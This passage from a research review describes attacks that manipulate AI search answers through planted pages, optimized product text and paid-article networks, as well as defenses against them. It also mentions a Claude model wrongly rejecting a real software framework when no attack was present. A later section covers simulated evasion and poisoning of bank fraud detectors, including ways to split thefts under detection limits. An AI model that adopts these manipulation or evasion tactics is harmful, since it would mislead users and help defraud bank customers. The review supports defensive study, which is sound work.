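| A false authority and two pages citing it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

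The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks succeeded more often when they used more distinct sources, but not when they repeated the same source. The models therefore responded to apparent agreement without reliably checking whether the sources were independent.

Some of Claude's resistance may come from a general distrust of unfamiliar products. In a separate test about installing software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw, a real framework for AI agents, in eight of ten cases with no attack. A model that rejected everything would also have an attack success rate of zero.

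### Why benchmark scores disagree

Marketers call the practice of editing content so that AI systems feature it more prominently generative engine optimization, or GEO. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods of doing this under the same conditions. A language model read a list of up to ten items, mostly products, and ranked them. The researchers then altered one item's description and had the model rank the list again. They measured

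rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1).

An item that rises from 7th to 4th in a list of ten has a gain of 3/9, or 0.33. Moving from last to first gives a gain of 1. Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, so the researchers shuffled each list into ten random orders and used the item's median rank. They used the same ten orders before and after the edit.

The best method, which repeatedly tried new wordings and kept those the model ranked highest, gained an average of 0.179, or between one and two places in a list of ten. Methods that computed text from the model's gradients gained at most 0.031, even though they had full access to its internals. Their text was optimized for a different ranking prompt than the one tested, and the advantage mostly didn't carry over. Having another language model rewrite the description gained up to 0.125 with no access to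 the ranking model.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The best method gained 0.32 on one set of product lists, but no method gained more than 0.07 on another. The test software mattered even more. One set of altered descriptions averaged 0.25 with its developers' own evaluation script but only 0.05 with the shared procedure.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report far stronger effects in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. Their best text moved the last of ten Amazon products to first place in 80.3% of trials. Without it, the last product almost never rose, because the models largely kept the products in the order they received them. The best method in the GEO-Bench comparison moved only 24% of its targets to first place, but Nimase and colleagues used different models and targeted every item in turn, whereas Jin and colleagues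 always promoted the last product.

Neither experiment required a search engine to retrieve the altered text first. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that supplying a page directly is a different test from passing it through retrieval. They also object to comparing a method that can only add a sentence with one that can rewrite the whole page, since the second may do better only because it has more freedom. They propose that benchmarks specify exactly which edits they allow.

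### Detecting and demoting altered pages

Nimase and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each description was written to influence a ranking. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. It then flagged 60% of the best method's texts when one model wrote them, but only 22% when another did. If an attacker had manipulated one description in every hundred, the lower detection rate would mean 27 false alarms for each manipulated description caught.

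In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose a defense called GEO Defender. They train the system that ranks retrieved pages to place an original page above a version rewritten to attract citations. They also give the answering model written advice on choosing sources. Another model compiles this advice from earlier successes and failures.

The researchers tested the defense on 616 sets of ten pages, each containing one rewritten page. On average across five models, the defense cut the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.32% to 6.20%. A filter for unnatural text made almost no difference, and a simple warning to the model reduced the rate only to 46.98%. On GPT-5.5, the reordering and the advice each cut the rate from about 45% to about 10%, and together they cut it to 5%. The defended models still used 94.12% as much material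 from the other pages as they did without an attack.

These results are impressive, but a lower citation rate is not always better. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, and some of the originals would presumably have been cited too. Ideally, a defense would return each page to the citation rate of its original version. A defense that pushes the rate toward zero may penalize an honest publisher who adds statistics and references to make a page more useful.

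### What a sound test requires

Researchers who plant a page can show that it is able to change an answer, but not how often this happens to the public, because they chose the question and supplied the page.

Answers also vary between runs, so a single query is weak evidence of a planted page's effect. If the page changes 30% of answers, someone who asks once has a 70% chance of getting an unaffected answer. Ten unaffected answers in a row are still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

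A sound test would use invented products, so that no genuine page could be the source of a claim about them. The researcher could create 40 products and randomly choose 20 to receive manipulated pages, giving the other 20 plain pages of similar length and quality. The plain pages are needed to separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being the only page on a subject, which alone may explain why Germain's article worked.

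The researcher would ask about the products before and after publishing the pages, repeating the questions many times in new sessions, on different days and in several wordings. Where possible, the researcher would record which pages the system retrieved, to distinguish a page that was never retrieved from one that was retrieved but did not affect the answer. Someone who did not know which pages were manipulated would score the answers. The researcher would then remove the pages and check whether the answers changed back.

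Suppose the system recommended a manipulated product in 45 of 100 answers and an unmanipulated one in 30 of 100. The estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. Asking about more products would improve the estimate more than repeating the same question, because repeated answers often draw on the same pages.

Nestaas and colleagues restricted their searches partly to keep fake cameras out of real shoppers' results. But measuring retrieval properly requires letting test pages compete in ordinary searches, where the public can find them, so the pages should be about something harmless, such as a hot dog contest.

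To estimate how common manipulation is, researchers would instead have to sample real user questions and investigate the pages behind the answers. They would also have to distinguish citations from recommendations. Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. Lily Ray, the search consultant whose tip led to Germain's test, found that Google's AI Overviews had cut citations of such lists by 38%, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Brands that ranked themselves first were missing from 83% of the AI answers that used their pages, so counting citations would greatly overstate how often the tactic worked. Paid articles on other companies' websites are harder to count because researchers must first trace who placed them, as in the network mapped in *GEOHunter* (2026).

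## A paid-article network cited by nine AI assistants

Businesses in China can pay a vendor to get their products into AI answers. The vendor writes articles that promote the client and publishes them through its own accounts on platforms that AI assistants search. Most of these articles look like ordinary buying guides and don't disclose who paid for them.

China Central Television demonstrated the method on March 15, 2026, in its annual consumer-rights broadcast. An industry insider used software to produce more than a dozen articles about a fictitious smart wristband. UDN's *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料*, a Taiwanese news report, says that an AI model was recommending the wristband two hours later. After three days and another 11 articles, two models ranked it near the top. Like the BBC's hot dog test, the demonstration did not show how often such articles reach the answers people ordinarily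 see.

For *GEOHunter*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Georgia Tech studied a network that was already selling this service. They paid for access, mapped the accounts that published the articles, and checked whether nine AI assistants cited those articles.

### From two purchased articles to 3,755 accounts

The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. Two accounts published them, one on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts written articles, and one on 360kuai, a news platform owned by the search company Qihoo 360. These were the only articles in the study that the researchers knew to be paid, and they had to infer whether the others were.

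A paid article can hide its sponsor but has to name the product, so the researchers used product names to find more accounts. They collected the titles of everything the two accounts had published and used a language model to pick out the names of likely clients. They discarded generic names and well-known brands, searched each platform for the rest, and recorded every account that had used one in a title. They also searched Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

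They accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were promoting two or more clients, sharing a title (or a very similar one) with another account promoting the same client, and posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then took more client names from the accepted accounts and continued the search with those.

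This produced 3,755 accounts on the three platforms. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 that were genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 for analysis. They classified 466,357 articles from these accounts as paid promotion, and call these articles placements.

The placement count looks more exact than it is. Only 11% of the placements named an identified client in the title. Software labeled the rest based on the wording of their titles or the history of the account. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but because most of those articles were placements, random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 77% of the time.

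### Checking who belongs to the network

To test the rule for accepting accounts, an annotator read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing the signs of coordination. The annotator judged 65 accounts to be part of the network and 7 to be ordinary. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 network accounts and 5 of the 7 ordinary ones. Its precision (the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network) and its recall (the share of network accounts that it accepted) were therefore both 60 out of 65, or 92.3%.

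The precision is high mainly because the sample contained so few ordinary accounts. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven, a false positive rate of 71%. At the same rates, it would accept about 92 of 100 network accounts and 71 of 100 ordinary ones, and its precision would fall to 56%.

The researchers acknowledge that seven accounts are too few to estimate the false positive rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. The true rate is probably below 71%, because the rule accepted only 67% of all active accounts found on Bilibili, a smaller share than in either group in the sample. Even so, an unknown number of the 1,985 accounts may belong to ordinary writers. The annotator also had to infer membership from published articles, because nobody outside the business has a list of its accounts.

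Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising, so the unlabeled paid articles the researchers were looking for are covert advertising even if everything in them is accurate. This is a clearer test than Google's, which depends on why a publisher hosts a page. But applying the law still requires evidence of payment, which the researchers had only for their own two articles.

### Articles written for machines to find

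Few people follow these accounts. The median network account on Bilibili had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets the researchers found there. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients and had 3 followers, but an AI assistant cited it in an answer about private hospitals.

Earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. In this network, by contrast, 96% of placements for smaller brands promoted ordinary goods and services, such as cat food, exam preparation and dehumidifiers. Health products made up 17% and financial services 14%, and bad recommendations in these categories can harm people.

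Listicles, which rank or recommend products in a category, rose from 16% of placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Their titles resemble what a buyer would type. In 2026, about half included the year, half repeated the main search term, and 63% referred to a ranking such as a top ten.

Most of the increase in listicles came from new accounts. Accounts that first appeared in 2025 published half of that year's placements, and 79% of their placements were listicles. Among 211 accounts that were busy in both years, the median share of listicles rose only from 7% to 10%.

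The 2024 figures deserve some caution because the researchers could collect data only from accounts that still existed in 2026, and they included only those that had posted since the start of 2025. The comparison therefore omits accounts that published press releases in 2024 and then closed.

### Testing whether accounts post together

Two accounts could promote the same air conditioner in the same week by coincidence. To measure coordination, the researchers took the weeks in which each account posted about a client and calculated the share in which at least one other account also posted about that client. An account that promoted a brand in ten weeks would score 60% if other accounts also promoted it in six of them.

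They then calculated how closely the accounts would align by chance. They shifted each account's calendar forward by a random number of weeks, moving any weeks past the end to the beginning. This kept each account's pattern of activity, including its busy spells and gaps, but broke any alignment with other accounts.

On Bilibili, the median client scored 61.5%, compared with 29.4% after shuffling. Of the 175 clients tested, 98 scored above chance at the 5% significance level, and luck alone would produce about nine. After a correction for the number of tests, 84 clients still scored significantly above chance.

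This result could be circular, because the researchers had accepted some accounts for posting about a client on the same day as others. When they repeated the test without the accounts that had qualified only in this way, 101 of 174 clients still exceeded chance. The evidence was weaker on the other two platforms, where 16 of 106 clients passed the corrected test on Baijiahao and none of 124 did on 360kuai.

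A shared event, such as a product launch or a shopping festival, might also prompt writers who have never been in contact to cover the same brand in one week, and sliding the calendars would remove that pattern too. The copying between platforms is harder to explain this way. Of 1,394 titles that appeared on Bilibili and then on Baijiahao, 49% reached Baijiahao within an hour. Of the 17 articles on one Baijiahao account, 16 had the same titles as articles on the Bilibili account that published the researchers' order, and the median gap between the matching articles was half a minute.

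### Tracing citations at three levels

In October 2026, the researchers put ten questions to nine AI assistants, usually three times each. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in a category that one of the network's clients was targeting, such as road bikes. The tenth asked for good GEO vendors and wasn't tied to a single client, so the researchers analyzed it separately.

The researchers checked whether each page cited by an assistant came from the network. This was often unclear because other websites copy the network's articles, so the researchers used three definitions of a network page, each broader than the last.

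Suppose an assistant cites an article about one of the network's bicycle brands. The citation counts at the strict level if a known network account published the article. It counts at the extended level if the article is on another website but has either nearly the same title as a network article for that brand or a network account's name in its byline. If the article just mentions the brand, the citation counts only at the broad level, even if an independent magazine wrote the article.

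The assistants cited 1,580 distinct pages that the researchers could retrieve. The network accounted for 4.5% of them (about 71 pages) at the strict level, 7.2% (about 114) at the extended level and 20% (about 316) at the broad level. The roughly 200 pages added at the broad level are a mixture of genuine coverage and placements that the researchers didn't recognize, and they had no way to separate the two.

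| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The count of nine assistants holds only under the broad definition of the network. ChatGPT did not cite the network at the extended level, so the pages it cited may all have been genuine coverage. The researchers tested ChatGPT through a third-party service running GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, so people using the current app may get different results.

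Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, probably has high figures because of where it searches. It drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. Of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in these questions, 13 were cited at least once, compared with 4 of 391 such accounts on Bilibili. A vendor may therefore gain more from choosing the right platform than from adding accounts.

The researchers chose categories that the network was targeting and based their questions on the titles of its articles, which should make those articles easier to retrieve. These percentages therefore don't estimate how much of AI search consists of paid articles, and the network's share across all the questions people ask is presumably much smaller.

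### Whether the answers named the clients

*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) treats citation and mention in the answer as separate stages, and a client presumably cares more about the mention.

The researchers tested this with 14 other clients that had run long campaigns. They asked one question about each client's product category and compared how often the answers named the client with how often they named a leading brand outside the network. Across 334 answers from eight assistants, the client appeared in 52% and the leading brand in 68%.

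The 334 answers are weaker evidence of this difference than 334 independent answers would be, because answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. After the researchers adjusted for this, the 95% confidence interval ran from 37 points below the leader to 7 points above it.

Clients that published more articles were not named more often in answers. The rank correlation between a client's number of articles over the past year and how often answers named it was −0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. With only 14 clients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. But a separate test of 40 clients, divided into four groups by number of articles, also showed no trend. Answers named the clients in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 cases.

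How often answers named the client varied widely by product category. In five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, at least 79% of answers named the client. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, at most 17% did. Clients did about equally well whether or not the category had a dominant brand, although the researchers had suspected that such a brand might crowd them out.

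They could not explain the pattern. One possible reason is that an assistant reads only a limited number of pages for each answer. If one article about a brand is already among them, further near-copies may add little. Companies that assistants rarely mention may also buy more articles, which would hide any benefit.

### Why naming does not show cause

The researchers questioned the assistants only after the campaigns were under way, so they had no earlier answers to compare. A client that appears in half of all answers might have appeared just as often without paying. Comparing a client with the category leaders shows how visible it is next to a famous brand, but not how visible it would be without the articles.

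In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The cited pages may have caused some of this difference, but a popular brand is more likely both to appear on the pages an assistant retrieves and to be recommended for other reasons.

Tracing an unusual phrase gives better evidence. A bicycle maker's campaign used 188 accounts to publish 1,185 placements. Many of them described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of its three answers about road bikes, and Gemini repeated it citing a network article on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

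The phrase makes coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't identify a particular placement as the cause. In one answer, Wenxin cited a network article and a page on a car website, and the two shared a passage of 2,630 characters. The researchers couldn't tell which page had copied the other or which had supplied the claim.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a placement. Its researchers bought one placement for $14 and included distinctive marker text in the article. Within an hour, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited the article and reproduced the markers, which could hardly have come from anywhere else. This is strong evidence, but only about one article on one assistant. *GEOHunter* has no results for Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

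When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending the firm. The vendors had more success advertising themselves. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promoted.

### The regulator's campaign and a change of format

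On April 30, six weeks after the broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. GMT8 Press's English version of the notice lists "malicious marketing using GEO" as a form of AI data poisoning. This use of "poisoning" is broader than usual, because an assistant can retrieve a planted article without being retrained.

In the campaign's first phase, the authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products and 6 million pieces of information and suspended over 26,000 accounts, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*. These totals also cover unregistered models, unlabeled AI-generated content and other violations, with no separate figure for GEO, so they reveal little about enforcement against paid articles.

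The number of network accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast. This is weak evidence that enforcement failed, because the researchers collected their data in October. Any account that a platform had deleted by then would be missing from every month's count, including those before the broadcast.

Titles that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that posed a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Ranked lists were the broadcast's main example, so vendors may have cut back on them to avoid attention. But December was three months before the broadcast, so some of the decline may have happened before it. Among 135 accounts with at least 20 placements both before and after the broadcast, the combined share of ranking titles fell from 54% to 40%, although the median account hardly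 changed.

The bicycle campaign published mostly rankings for months, then switched within days to other kinds of articles. Rankings made up 87 of its 118 placements from March to August, but only 9 of 80 in early September. Many of the new articles warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" standing. Most of the accounts that posted them had published the client's rankings in August.

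*GEOHunter* notes that the switch coincided with a September 2 bulletin from the regulator, but says its data cannot link the two. The connection looks even weaker given the bulletin's contents. *GEOHunter* describes the bulletin as naming GEO marketing. The April notice did, but the bulletin's text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) never mentions GEO. It concerns AI-generated falsehoods, impersonation, violent content and harm to minors, among other things.

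Another possible explanation for the switch is the advertising industry's standard for GEO, which distinguishes optimization from manipulation. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* dates the standard's publication to September 9–14, slightly after the switch, but the drafting committee had been meeting since April, so vendors could have known what was coming. The client may also have ordered something different. The titles alone are not enough to tell whether the switch was an attempt to escape detection or reflected a change in what customers wanted to buy.

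### Estimating the accounts nobody found

The researchers stopped searching a platform when, on average, fewer than 15% of the accounts returned by the last five searches were new members of the network. This shows that further searching had become inefficient, but not how many accounts remained unfound.

To estimate that number, they used Chao2, a formula that the statistician Anne Chao developed for ecology, where a survey of a forest will always miss some species. Here each search for a client's name counts as a survey. The formula uses the accounts that turned up least often:

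accounts missed ≈ (accounts found in exactly one search)² / (2 × accounts found in exactly two searches)

Suppose the searches find 100 accounts, 40 of them in only one search, 20 in exactly two, and 40 in three or more. The formula gives 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 missed accounts, so the network would have about 140 accounts, and the searches would have found 71% of them.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine that every account has the same small chance of appearing in any given search, and appears in λ searches on average. Over many searches, the numbers of accounts found zero times, once and twice will be close to the ratio

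1 : λ : λ²/2.

In the example, half as many accounts appeared twice as once, so λ/2 = 1/2 and λ = 1. The number that never appeared should therefore equal the number that appeared once, which is 40.

In practice, some accounts are easier to find than others. In the example, 40 accounts appeared in three or more searches, but only about nine would have if every account had been equally likely to appear. Busy accounts that promote many clients keep reappearing, while obscure ones may never appear. This variation tends to make the formula underestimate how many accounts the searches missed, so its result is better read as a minimum.

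For Bilibili, the researchers used the 375 names that had led to at least one network account. They estimated that name searches could reach 3,639 network accounts (95% confidence interval 3,459 to 3,850), of which they had found 2,397, or about 66%. Their estimated coverage was 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. By these estimates, they missed roughly 1,650 accounts across the three platforms.

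Two features of the study could distort the estimate in opposite directions. The searches were not independent, because the researchers took new names from accounts they had already found. They may have kept searching the same part of the network, which would make coverage look better than it was. Wrongly including accounts from outside the network would make coverage look worse. An ordinary writer who once reviewed a client's product would probably appear in only one search, and the formula squares the number of accounts found only once. If 10 of the 40 such accounts in the example did not belong to the network, removing them would lower the estimate of missed accounts from 40 to 22.5.

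The coverage figures also apply only to accounts that a name search could find. They exclude accounts that name clients only in the text of their articles, not in the titles, and accounts whose clients the researchers never searched for. The assistants cited 29 Baijiahao accounts that the searches had not found, and 12 of those passed the test for membership in the network.

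## Simulated attacks on bank fraud detectors with real transaction data

Researchers who simulate bank fraud invent fraudulent transfers and add them to records of real customers' transfers. They know which transfers they added, whereas the researchers who mapped the paid-article network had to infer which accounts belonged to it. Fraud researchers can therefore count exactly how many of their own frauds a detector misses, but it is much harder to tell how often criminals evade a bank's detector.

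### What a detector calculates from a transfer

The raw features of an online transfer include the amount and the recipient's account number, which the customer enters, and the time and internet address of the connection, which the bank records. The bank's software combines these with the customer's earlier transfers to calculate aggregated features, such as how far the amount is from the customer's average, how many transfers the customer has made in the past day, and whether the recipient is new.

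A thief who has taken over an account can choose the amount and time of a transfer. The recipient has to be an account the thief or an accomplice controls, so it is usually new to the victim. The connection will probably look unfamiliar too, unless the thief works through malware on the victim's device. The thief cannot edit the victim's earlier transfers, so they control most aggregated features only indirectly or not at all.

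Within these limits, the thief can pick amounts and times that resemble the victim's habits. Researchers call this mimicry.

### Spreading out a theft of €10,000

Suppose a customer makes about 11 transfers a month, averaging €400 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of €300. The customer's monthly totals average €4,400, with a standard deviation of €1,500. A thief wants to take €10,000.

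A single €10,000 transfer would be (10,000 − 400)/300 = 32 standard deviations above the customer's average. Splitting the theft into 24 transfers of about €417 makes each amount look ordinary, but making 24 transfers in one day is unusual. Making one transfer a day avoids that problem, but the monthly total is still far too high to look ordinary.

Banksealer, a detection system used by an Italian bank, limits a customer's total spending and number of transfers to one standard deviation above the customer's average. For monthly spending, this limit would be €5,900. In an average month, a thief could make three transfers without exceeding the limits.

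| Plan | Each amount, in standard deviations above average | Thief's transfers per day | Added to monthly total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 32 | 1 | €10,000 | None |
| 24 transfers in a day | 0.06 | 24 | €10,000 | 1 day |
| One transfer a day | 0.06 | 1 | €10,000 | 24 days |
| Three transfers a month | 0.06 | 1 at most | About €1,250 | 8 months |

The slowest plan gives the customer eight months to notice the theft, and the detector could raise an alarm at each transfer. If it has a 5% chance of flagging each one, the probability that all 24 get through is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The bank will probably catch the thief, but often after losing some money. If it freezes the account at the first alarm and recovers nothing, the thief takes about €5,600 on average. A single transfer that the bank had a 95% chance of stopping would bring in €500 on average.

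In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) treated mimicry as an optimization problem. Their attacker maximized the total stolen while keeping each transfer's risk score, the total amount, and the daily and monthly number of transfers below Banksealer's limits. They assumed that the attacker knew how Banksealer worked and had watched each victim long enough to estimate those limits. Banksealer still detected up to 80% of the frauds, with a false positive rate below 10%. If the false positive rate was close to 10%, the bank could not have used the system this way, because its analysts could check only 1% to 5% of transactions.

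### The first attacks with a surrogate model

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) replaced the known limits with a surrogate model in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. They knew of no earlier work that applied adversarial machine learning to bank fraud.

The researchers had two sets of real transfers from one banking group, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Experts had inspected both sets and removed the frauds, so the researchers added simulated frauds based on common phishing and malware schemes. They trained the attacker's surrogate model on the older data and the bank's detectors on the newer data.

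For each victim, the attacker had a month of past transfers. The attack software generated possible fraudulent transfers with different amounts and times, calculated the aggregated features each would produce, and gave these to the surrogate. The attacker submitted only the transfers the surrogate classified as legitimate. The bank's detector then flagged the most suspicious 1% of all transfers, roughly the share a bank's staff could inspect.

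The software started from transfers that the attacker could make, so it avoided the textbook attack's problem of producing altered features that match no real payment. The textbook attack also worked poorly against a model other than the one it was designed for. In a separate test, a gradient attack fooled the neural network it was computed on 99.3% of the time, but fooled a random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote) only 16.1% of the time.

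The researchers tried three plans, ranging from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The table gives the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The first column of figures shows how many ordinary simulated frauds each detector missed in earlier tests.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attacker's transfers missed | Victims with at least one fraud flagged |
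|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects earlier ones) | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (analysts' feedback trains the model) | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The study's headline evasion rate is 60% to 100%, although some individual results were as low as 45%. The attack clearly worked against the random forest, which went from missing 4% of frauds to missing about 60%. The Banksealer results are much less informative because the system already missed 89% of ordinary frauds with the settings the bank's analysts had left in place, which mainly targeted foreign transfers.

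The evasion rates are also averages across victims, which makes the attack look more profitable than it was. Under the plan with 20 transfers per victim, the random forest missed an average of 63% of the fraudulent transfers against each victim. But the attacker stole only 28% of the money they tried to transfer, or €650,507 of about €2.3 million. The attack must have failed more often on victims targeted with more transfers. Carminati and colleagues concluded that the high chance of detection would make the method very unattractive to a real criminal facing a random forest.

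Partial knowledge of the detector helped little. When the attacker knew which features the random forest used, evasion ranged from 52% to 65%, about the same as without that knowledge. Full knowledge raised evasion to 100% against every detector by design, since the attacker could test each transfer on an exact copy of the detector and submit only those that passed. Full knowledge did not always increase the amount stolen. With five transfers per victim, the attacker stole €7.7 million from the bank with the random forest, compared with €8.1 million without any knowledge of the detector, because the copy rejected more of the planned transfers.

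Both datasets came from the same bank, so the surrogate was trained on data from customers much like the victims. A criminal with another bank's data might do worse, and even an old dataset would be hard to get.

### How retraining can turn evasion into poisoning

Customers' habits change, so banks retrain their detectors on recent transfers. A fraud that the detector misses can then become part of what it learns from. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated the following cycle:

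1. The attacker submits a transfer that resembles the victim's habits, and the detector passes it.
2. The bank stores the transfer as legitimate. It now counts toward the victim's averages and joins the training data.
3. One or two weeks later, the bank retrains the detector on data that includes the fraud.
4. The attacker submits larger transfers. The cycle repeats until the detector flags one and the bank freezes the victim's account.

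The victim's averages shift even before the retraining. If the customer in the earlier example has 11 transfers averaging €400 on record and three fraudulent transfers of €600 get through, the average rises to €443. A transfer of €700 then looks slightly less unusual.

The researchers tested the attack on six detectors, running it for two months against 30 victims at a time. When the attacker had little or no knowledge of the detector, average losses ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, and the detectors eventually flagged a fraud against 53% to 91% of victims. The amount stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week.

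This growth is weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems, because the attacker's strategy was to try to take more money each time. The attacker made only one to three of every 10,000 transfers in the data, probably too few to change a model of the whole bank by much, though they could shift a victim's own averages considerably. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks also made little difference in most cases. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack against a detector that the bank never retrained, which would have been a clearer test.

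Their results for a defense are more convincing. They copied random legitimate transfers, kept the amounts and times, and changed details that a thief cannot easily imitate, such as the recipient and the connection. They labeled the copies as fraud and retrained the detector on the ones it missed.

Against an attacker with limited knowledge, this defense cut losses with a boosted-tree detector to at most €3,270, down from between €117,235 and €264,530. It worked less well with the active-learning system, where losses rose 32% in one case. Even an attacker who knew every detail of the detector and the defense stole 18% to 84% less, though the detectors still flagged none of that attacker's transfers.

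The defense also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. Most of the detectors had already flagged about 5% of legitimate transfers. At that rate, false alarms would rise from 5,000 per 100,000 legitimate transfers to between 5,700 and 9,100, which might be more than a bank could investigate.

The defense worked mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. If that fraud got through, the detector was worse at catching later ones. In some tests, the amount stolen grew faster from week to week than it had without the defense, although the total was smaller because the attacker had fewer victims left.

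### Learning by trial and error

The attacks described so far require victims' transaction histories, which the researchers assumed a criminal would steal using malware. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that stealing histories is much harder than stealing or cloning a card and would limit how many people a criminal could attack. Their attacker has no histories and no data for training a surrogate.

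Instead, the attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favor those that earn a reward. The program sets the details it controls in a card payment, such as the amount, and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not. It gradually shifts toward choices that have worked, but keeps trying others in case they work better.

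In one test on simulated card payments, the attacker could neither see nor control the features based on the history of the card or the payment terminal. Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 frauds succeeded on average, and 97% succeeded over 4,000 frauds. Against a random forest, only 24% succeeded on average over the first 300 frauds and 28% over 4,000, not much more than the 18% of ordinary frauds that the forest missed.

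The attack was more successful against random forests on real European card payments from 2013, with average success of 64% to 91% over 4,000 frauds. But the dataset's publishers had transformed its features mathematically, which hid what they meant, so the researchers chose at random which features the attacker controlled. A real fraudster could not set such features directly. The simulated payments are a more realistic test in this respect.

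In the study's model, the attacker also learns immediately whether each payment succeeded. In practice, a bank might accept a payment and block the card after an analyst reviews it, so the program would receive a reward for a choice that had failed. The modeled detector also blocks the card whenever it blocks a payment, so 4,000 attempts with a 28% success rate would use up 2,880 cards.

Lunghi and colleagues describe the attack as a way to test detectors and say it is not an immediate threat to any real system. To become one, it would have to handle features such as merchant categories, limits on how often a card can be used, and delayed feedback.

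### Which changes count as possible

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of such experiments depend on what the attacker is allowed to change. They used gradients to attack neural networks trained on online card payments and on loans, then counted the valid altered records that changed a model's decision.

Many altered records were invalid. For example, a payment might come from a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard, or a loan's monthly installment might not match its size, interest rate and length. The researchers could repair these records at each step of the attack or discard them afterward. In the strictest version, they repaired the records and prevented the attacker from altering features outside a customer's control, such as credit-bureau records.

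| How the researchers limited the attack | Card payments: valid changed decisions | Loans: valid changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded invalid records afterward | 0 | 3.7 |
| Repaired records during the attack | 93.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Repaired records and allowed only changes within the attacker's control | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

The figures are averages over three runs, on about 11,800 payments and 26,800 loans. The attack on the loan model rarely produced valid records, so someone who only discarded the invalid ones would wrongly conclude that the model was almost immune.

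Limiting what the attacker controlled had opposite effects on the two datasets. The payment model relied mostly on information a fraudster cannot change, so the attack nearly stopped working. The loan model relied heavily on details a borrower supplies, such as income and the amount requested, and the limit helped the attack, apparently by preventing changes that would have made a record invalid.

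These counts do not directly measure successful fraud. They include decisions that changed in either direction, so some could be legitimate payments that the model began to flag. The loan model also predicts default, and most people who default are not committing fraud. But the comparison is a good reason to distrust any evasion rate reported without a list of what the attacker could change.

### From simulated attacks to real banks

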